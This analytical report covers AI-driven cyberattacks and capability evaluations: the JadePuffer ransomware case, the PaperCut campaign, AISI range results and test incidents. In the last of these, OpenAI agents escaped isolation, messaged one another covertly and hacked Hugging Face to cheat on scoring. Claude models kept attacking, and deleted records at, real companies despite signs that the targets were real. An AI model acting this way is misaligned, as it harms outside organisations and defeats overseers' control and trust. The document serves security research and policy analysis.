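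The agent's search for access keys on the Langflow server also explains a misunderstanding about which AI the attacker used. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports evidence of "multiple models" in the attack and mentions access keys for four AI companies' services. In Clark's report, those keys are among the things the agent was looking for, so they show what the attacker wanted to steal. Nobody has established which model, or how many, ran the attack.

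### What the person did

Within days, Clark clarified to CyberScoop that a human "still set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim.

The person probably supplied a password as well, though how they got it is a guess. The agent logged in to the second server's database with the highest level of access, using credentials that Sysdig never saw it collect. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints the start of a TechCrunch story, cites Clark as saying that someone had obtained them in an earlier break-in and handed them over. But Clark's own report describes their origin as "unknown", and CyberScoop presents the earlier break-in as an inference from the evidence.

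HSToday argues that none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim, which is fair, because "end-to-end" can mean from the first break-in to the ransom note. But someone had already picked the second server as the target and had the password to it. The agent didn't discover a valuable target and work its way towards it, and it doesn't seem to have found anything on the first server that gave it access to the second.

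Once inside, the agent attacked the configuration service in several ways at once, gave up on one method when a reply showed that it wouldn't work, and appears to have chosen which databases to delete. So the AI carried out the attack and directed it from step to step. It is less clear whether the AI also decided to destroy the databases. Clark acknowledges that Sysdig can't see the agent's instructions, and the operator may have ordered the destruction from the start.

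Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought much of the coverage had overlooked this person. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Walton's complaint that writers were using "JadePuffer" for the AI when Sysdig had given the name to its operator. Walton also thought the operator looked unskilled, because they let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key, and didn't provide their own Bitcoin address for the ransom.

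Walton is probably right about the lack of skill, or at least of care. But the same mistakes suggest that the person wasn't supervising closely, since anyone who hoped to be paid and was reading each step should have noticed that the key was about to be lost. They are therefore modest evidence for Clark's view that the agent ran this part of the attack by itself. They also weaken his conclusion that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent", because this agent was able to destroy a database but mishandled the extortion. ZeroFox, which also tracks criminals' use of AI, expects extortion demands produced by autonomous agents to be broken fairly often for now.

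### The decryption key and the ransom address

Some of the confusion about the ransom comes from mixing up two attacks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the attacker's return in July with better tools.

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A third party's database server | The Langflow server itself |
| Ransomware | Scripts that the agent wrote as it went | A purpose-built program that looked for about 180 types of file, including AI models |
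| Decryption key | Displayed once and never saved | Stored in a form that the attacker could unlock |
| How to pay | A Bitcoin address and an email address | Instructions to write to the same email address |

In June, the agent generated a random key, encrypted the records with it and displayed it once. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. That is very likely but not certain, because the agent could evidently read the results of its other payloads. The key may have appeared in its session too, and an operator who kept a full log might still have it. A key wouldn't have restored the databases that the agent deleted outright. The agent noted in its code that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

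The accounts of the Bitcoin address differ more. The note contained an address that belongs to a working wallet, so a victim who paid would have lost the money to whoever controls it. According to Clark, the wallet has received about 46 bitcoin in its history, and its owner has moved every deposit elsewhere at once. Expel's summary, which says there was no address, is therefore not quite correct. Nor is Forkast's account, which says that Sysdig thought the agent had probably invented the address and that payment could not have worked.

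But that somebody was probably not the attacker. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it will have appeared many times in models' training data. Clark leaves open whether the agent reproduced it from its training data or the attacker supplied it as their own wallet. The first explanation is much more likely. Bitcoin addresses are long and effectively random, so nobody gets the documentation's example by chance, and it could be the attacker's wallet only if the attacker were the one person who controls that address. The attacker could also have pasted it in as a placeholder and forgotten to change it, which would be just as amateurish as Walton thought.

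On the podcast, Morin said that both ransom notes contained the same wallet, which would have made it more likely to be the operator's own. The July note that Clark published contains an email address but no wallet, and his report uses that address to link the two attacks. Morin probably meant the email address. Its reappearance suggests that it was the operator's real contact and that a person had given it to the agent. A victim in June could therefore have written to the attacker and found out where to send the money, but would probably have got nothing in return.

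The July attack adds some evidence about the agent's abilities. When the attacker's first attempt to deliver the ransomware failed, the agent spent about five and a half minutes writing and correcting scripts until it had another way to run it. Clark compares this with the 31-second correction. This recovery is more impressive because the agent had to replace its whole approach. The person also contributed more than before. Clark thinks the attacker had put work into reusable tools between the attacks, though he suspects that AI helped to build the ransomware. The server held no AI models to destroy.

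### Two other fast thefts

JadePuffer wasn't Sysdig's first case. Clark said in August that the company was tracking more than 100 attackers who use a model in this way, most of whom do little beyond breaking in and stealing credentials. Check Point Research's July report included an earlier Sysdig case, in which AI worked inside a network and copied out a database in under an hour.

On that description, the AI carried out the theft and probably chose many of the steps. A person must have done the setup if Clark is right that "there's always a human behind it". The time taken is much weaker evidence of AI than JadePuffer's 31 seconds. A skilled attacker who knows where a database is can empty it well within an hour, and a script can do it faster, so the evidence for AI has to come from how the intruder reacted along the way.

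Google's September case, the password theft that took under six hours, raises the same difficulty on a longer timescale. The agents planned the theft and carried it out, so they did more than a model that only writes code on request. But a person could have stepped in dozens of times during those hours. Google evidently didn't consider the attack fully autonomous, since it didn't claim to have seen a fully autonomous attack until November. A person presumably provided the agents and the goal, and may have made some of the decisions during the attack.

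### The PaperCut campaign

For one large campaign, investigators can compare the victims' experiences with the attacker's own files. PaperCut makes print management software, and many of its customers are schools. It released emergency fixes for two flaws on 27 August 2026, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, an attacker began comparing the old and new versions of the software to find the flaws, much as exploit_agent does.

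GreyNoise, a company that watches attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next. The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, started with an empty folder and made the first real break-in just under four hours later. The main campaign began the next morning, using hundreds of AI agents. By the end of 2 September it had reached at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers were in education.

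A victim would have seen the intruder move very quickly. The campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and at one American high school it went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes. Anyone judging by speed alone would conclude that an AI was making the decisions.

The attacker's files suggest a different explanation for much of that speed. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes a server the company found after stopping an attack on a PaperCut system. By the time of the main campaign, the attacker had used AI to write, test and repair ordinary programs that could handle up to 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times. The 26 seconds therefore mainly measure how fast a finished program can run. The attacker used AI to build the program and to decide what to change when it failed.

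The attack often failed, and one file sorts 291 unsuccessful targets by what went wrong so that the next attempt could handle each group differently. The first full run had 517 targets, which would leave 226 successes if both figures refer to the same run. That is very close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 systems by the end of that day. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified, although GreyNoise says the attacker hadn't yet followed up on every break-in.

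The files also show human involvement that no victim could have seen. Blackpoint Cyber found an AI assistant's progress notes, which mention work the user had requested and a long scan the user had interrupted. GreyNoise reports that, 80 minutes into the project, the AI asked the attacker for permission to continue. The next recorded step came about five minutes later.

The person did most of the setup by providing the servers and the goal, and the AI helped with the rest by building the tools and the lists of targets. They both directed the work, with the person requesting tasks and stopping them while the AI diagnosed failures and planned the next changes. Agents and the programs they had written did nearly all the execution.

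The attacker instructed the agents to leave alone a list of 28 countries, beginning with Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 servers in eight of those countries. GreyNoise treats this as the agents disobeying, though it doesn't know why they did. The cause may instead have been wrong location data, because the attacker used a free database to work out where each server was, and such databases contain errors. Sixteen of the 20 servers were in Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep those four countries out of new target lists, so a person or one of the agents had apparently noticed the problem.

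## Controlled tests of what AI can do without a person

Testers control the whole experiment, so they can rule out a person secretly giving instructions, which investigators of real attacks can seldom do. The testers give a model a goal and a practice network, then leave it alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted by TechInformed. More than 100 experts worked on the report, which came out on 3 February 2026 with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In research, agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of how far an attack had got and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. AI still helped attackers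 most with preparation, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report.

Small weaknesses compound over a long attack. If an attack has 32 equally hard steps and a single failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents can retry a failed step. But they show how a model can be quite good at every part of an attack and still rarely complete one, and why a modest improvement can suddenly change that.

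### How a cyber range works

Most of the evidence since February comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are controlled, simulated networks.

AISI began with simpler "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden data. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the change, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced AI, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly. They also test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to combine many.

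The range with the longest public record is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment. AISI records how many steps a model completes and whether it reaches the end. Each attempt on these ranges is usually limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

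The testers choose the target, tell the model what to achieve and give it access to the network, so it doesn't have to get in by itself. After that, the model directs and carries out the whole attack.

A range also leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that its ranges had no active defenders and that models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. A noisy attack could therefore score as well as a quiet one. The early ranges also had a deliberately planted route to the goal, so a model that kept looking was looking for something that existed. A real intruder has no such assurance, and the network may contain old or badly documented systems that no test designer would think to include. (Nor are ranges always sealed, since models in some 2026 tests reached real systems outside.)

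### From three attempts in ten to eight

The February finding fairly described the models available at the time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and no model completed the whole attack.

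In the paper's tests, models also got further when they had more computing power. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power, performance rose by a roughly similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore make some extra progress by spending more money, without needing more skill.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had doubled the earlier score. AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5 in time for its July system card, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks.

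| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 |
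| July | Cooling Tower | Opus 5, early version | None |
| July | Doing Life | Opus 5, early version | None, but reached step 22 of 23 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably. A model that succeeds half the time on average will complete three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six. The difference between GPT-5.5's two scores could easily be luck, and even Mythos Preview's improvement could partly be luck. But no model completed the range before April, and several have done so repeatedly since, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

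Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds ordinary protection, including antivirus software on every machine. As of July, no model had finished it, but Opus 5 had come close. AISI took this as evidence that models can get through a small network with basic protection if nobody responds to the attack.

The Cooling Tower results are harder to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack a factory. Opus 5 failed too, although it did better than the later version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. AISI draws no strong conclusion about industrial systems from these results. The Mexican breach doesn't support one either, since Claude found the water utility's control server but couldn't get into it.

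### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses one of the main objections to the earlier ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network whose designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed its security. Nobody had deliberately left a way through, so a model had to find a route that AISI hadn't planned.

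AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

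A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so twelve straight successes don't prove that a model will always succeed. Even a 78% success rate would be reliable enough for most criminals, though, particularly at $50 an attempt.

Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, because AISI ran all three on the same range and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage. But an error that helps every model can still turn a very hard task into one that only the best models can do, so repeating the test without the error would be useful.

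AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop customers from using them for attacks. The test therefore measured what the models can do, and a member of the public who asked the released version to do the same might not succeed. There was also no security team watching the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted about its harder ranges, still took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

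The experts' February statement no longer holds for simulated company networks without defenders, because two models can now reliably complete a long attack on such a network without human help. There is less evidence for networks with defenders, and it is more mixed.

### Defenders, noise and real systems

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has built CyScenarioBench, a set of scenarios that draws on real incidents and has some features that AISI's ranges lack. Its simulated networks have monitoring that responds to an intruder and employees who vary in how careful they are about security. A model has to choose between routes and recover when one fails, both of which the International AI Safety Report identified as weak points for models.

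Models do worse on challenges with responsive defences. Anthropic ran nine of these and reports that Opus 5 solved 33.7% on average, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 47.0% for the more capable Mythos 5. In earlier AISI tests, an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Responsive defences could account for much of the gap between Opus 5's two results, though the nine challenges may also be harder in other ways.

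Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The average matters more than the number of scenarios solved to an attacker who may get only one chance at a particular victim.

GPT-6 Astra made no real progress over GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. Irregular also sets shorter tasks that each test one kind of skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are only 22 of these tasks across all skills, so the evasion score can't be based on many. Still, the score matters because Zero Energy didn't require evasion, the skill an intruder needs most when somebody is watching. The result fits Google's observation that real autonomous attacks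 leave easily noticed traces.

The best test on unfamiliar real systems is Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, but it solved more of the hard ones (39%) than the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

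AISI found that a model could chain five steps to get from an ordinary user's account on one of the institute's own platforms to other people's data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one case at one organisation, and the model didn't have to break in from outside. But nobody had planted the weakness as a test, so the result is better evidence about real networks than another success on a planted route.

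### Measuring AI against people

To compare AI with people, AISI estimates how long a person would need for each task in a set of short tests separate from the ranges. It timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate.

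Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview, with the same token limit, then succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimated would take a person at least eight hours.

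Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or nearly five doublings. At the February rate, that would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview appeared well under a year after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the jump a little, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model at the time, and six tasks are a weak basis for any trend. But AISI can no longer measure a precise upper limit for the best models, because its tests don't include long enough tasks.

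Time horizons compare a model working alone with a person working alone, so they can't measure how much a person adds by steering the model, which is the main uncertainty in the Mexican breach and several of the other real cases. Cyber range tests can't measure this either, because no person helps the model during them.

The research organisation RAND studied the opposite arrangement, in which a person carries out the attack and AI helps. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes RAND's randomised controlled trial, commissioned by AISI, of how access to AI affects lower-skilled attackers. The 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. This is the right design for assessing cases like the FortiGate campaign, where a novice seems to have relied on models for most of the judgement. But the trial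 can't measure how much human help an AI needs, and it ended before Mythos Preview came out, so the help its participants received is a poor guide to what a novice could get now.

### Finding flaws is a separate ability

Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, using crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147. The model gets the crashes and has to turn one into a working exploit. It has five tries at each of 50 types of crash, or 250 tries in all.

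| Model | Working exploits out of 250 | At least partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |

All three models usually made at least partial progress, but they differed much more in how often they produced a full exploit. Mythos 5 almost always turned partial progress into a full exploit, while Opus 4.8 did so about one time in eight. The test supplies the crashes, so it measures writing exploits more than finding vulnerabilities.

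In Anthropic's other test, the model must also find the flaw itself, in open-source software with about 830 starting points. Mythos 5 produced at least a crash on 80% of its targets but took complete control of only 13 targets. Opus 5 had almost exactly the same crash rate and took complete control of 4. These models now find flaws in programs fairly routinely, but they still have difficulty turning them into serious attacks from scratch.

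OpenAI's models have improved in the same way. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The company worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 more recent ones from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GPT-6 Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. Irregular's tests revealed several more zero-days, including one in a widely used database system.

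These results show that AI can do some of the rarest and best-paid work in hacking, but they don't by themselves show that it can run an attack. The Firefox test and Irregular's test of a common browser both left out the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a harmful web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have to get a victim to open the page, get past the sandbox, and find and steal something valuable.

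Running an attack doesn't require this ability either. The FortiGate attacker exploited no software flaw, and JadePuffer got in through one that had been public for about a year. AISI's ranges mostly contain ordinary weaknesses like these, such as outdated software and reused passwords. This may be why AISI found Mythos 5 and Opus 5 about equally good at The Last Ones, even though Mythos 5 wrote far more Firefox exploits.

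An AI that can find new flaws as well as use known ones is a more dangerous attacker, because it may get into an organisation that has fixed every known flaw, where an AI that could use only known flaws would fail. Zero Energy suggests that the best models are starting to be able to do something like this across a whole network.

### Models that no company can watch

The leading models in these tests are "closed", meaning people can use them only through services their developers control. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the model itself, so anyone can download and run it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use or withdraw access, and users can remove the safeguards.

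In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Anthropic announced the first Mythos Preview in early April 2026, so if Epoch AI's figure holds, attackers should have been able to download a comparable model by early November. A downloadable match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, would arrive in May or June 2027. But AISI cautions that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, well short of completing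 it.

A low price makes a weaker model more useful to attackers than its score suggests. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed clearly worse than GLM-5.2, but an attacker targeting thousands of neglected systems needs only a few of them to be easy to break into.

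In forum posts that Check Point Research collected early in 2026, criminals found self-hosted models disappointing, but they were writing before GLM-5.2 existed. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Turning fixes into exploits is the hardest part of what exploit_agent does, and an attacker could do it on private machines where no AI company would see it.

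Governments seem to have accepted that they can't keep these abilities from attackers. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026) read the warning as an admission that it was too late to restrict these abilities to well-meaning users, and thought open-weight models had made the argument over access to Mythos largely pointless. That conclusion may be too strong, since a six-month delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the better models first.

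## Company tests in which AI broke into real systems

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. Testers had told the models to attack a practice target, and no criminals were involved.

These accidents fall between the controlled tests and the criminal cases. The targets were real companies with real data and their existing defences. But people had set an attack exercise and supplied the tools and computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic had removed or weakened the usual safeguards. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the models in the OpenAI case had instructions to hack but none to break into another company's servers.

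People made the decision to attack, but the models had some part in choosing the targets. Live Science's claim in *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* that no model decided by itself to attack random targets is therefore more accurate about the decision to attack than about the choice of target. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to go after Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 systems before it broke into one. In most of the criminal cases, by contrast, a person picked the victim.

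### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack earlier that week "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and reported the attack to law enforcement.

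Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents broke out of an environment that was meant to keep them off the internet, then went to Hugging Face for help cheating on the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report gave a fuller account on 26 August. The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few accounts on other services and got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The company's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way".

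Hugging Face caught the intruder within days with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. OpenAI took longer, although it was running the agents. In late May, some of its staff had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after the main break-in began.

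This intrusion is among the best corroborated of those run by AI, because Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the AI's owner, kept separate records that matched. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It had also replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, as part of its own response, before OpenAI contacted it about them. Anthropic's account of the AI's work in the 2025 espionage campaign had no such outside check.

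Hugging Face's first account also shows the limits of what a victim can tell from an attack's traces. The company correctly concluded that AI agents were working autonomously. But it thought they belonged to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, who was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The company did find the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, but a criminal could have broken into that server first.

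### How the agents directed one another

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

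The agents did much of the work that a human operator did in Mexico. One handed out hundreds of assignments in the cheating effort that led to the attack. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. Requiring approval gives people little control if an agent will accept another agent's approval instead of a person's.

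Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym test was scored. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents stuck on them soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

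The researchers had unusually good access, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded how far the agents got into Hugging Face. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their findings are therefore stronger on why and how the agents they studied cooperated than on how much damage those agents did.

Hugging Face, the victim, told Fortune (2026) that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical review, said the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Criminals who wanted to do damage would have no reason to show that restraint.

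### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It asks the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices the suit calls risky. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

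### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It disclosed the fourth on 9 September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

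All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
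|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

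In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely but doesn't consider it more severe than the others.

In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 case had done the most harm. The models had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account added that records had been deleted.

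Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident and up to three months to notice the others, the earliest of which were in April. By 30 July, it had contacted two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Autonomous attacks may leave a noisy trail, as Google found with exploit_agent, but this helps only organisations that monitor for it.

The three incidents in the July account involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. Most of the other runs probably had no open connection, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them.

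### Whether Claude knew that the targets were real

Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. Its testers had told Claude it had no internet access, so Claude had "arguably reasonably" assumed real systems were part of the exercise.

In September, the company withdrew that explanation. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, which led them to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

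The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. Anthropic then restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

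The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The most reassuring part of the July account had been that the research model stopped. But when Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

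Others put more of the blame on the testers. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. He wrote it the day after the July disclosure, so he didn't have the results of the later experiments. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But poor isolation explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why Mythos 5 missed signs that fresh copies of it could see.

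Under either explanation, Claude directed the attack for hours without help. The difference matters more to someone planning a crime, because a model that explains away signs of a real target should be easier to deceive. The spies in the 2025 case deceived Claude about the purpose of their work. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it has released, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

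AISI reported on 4 August that, in one of its tests, Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The Meta and Google cases

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The victim remained anonymous. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by The Information that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026)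 that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. A letter released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal testing standards.

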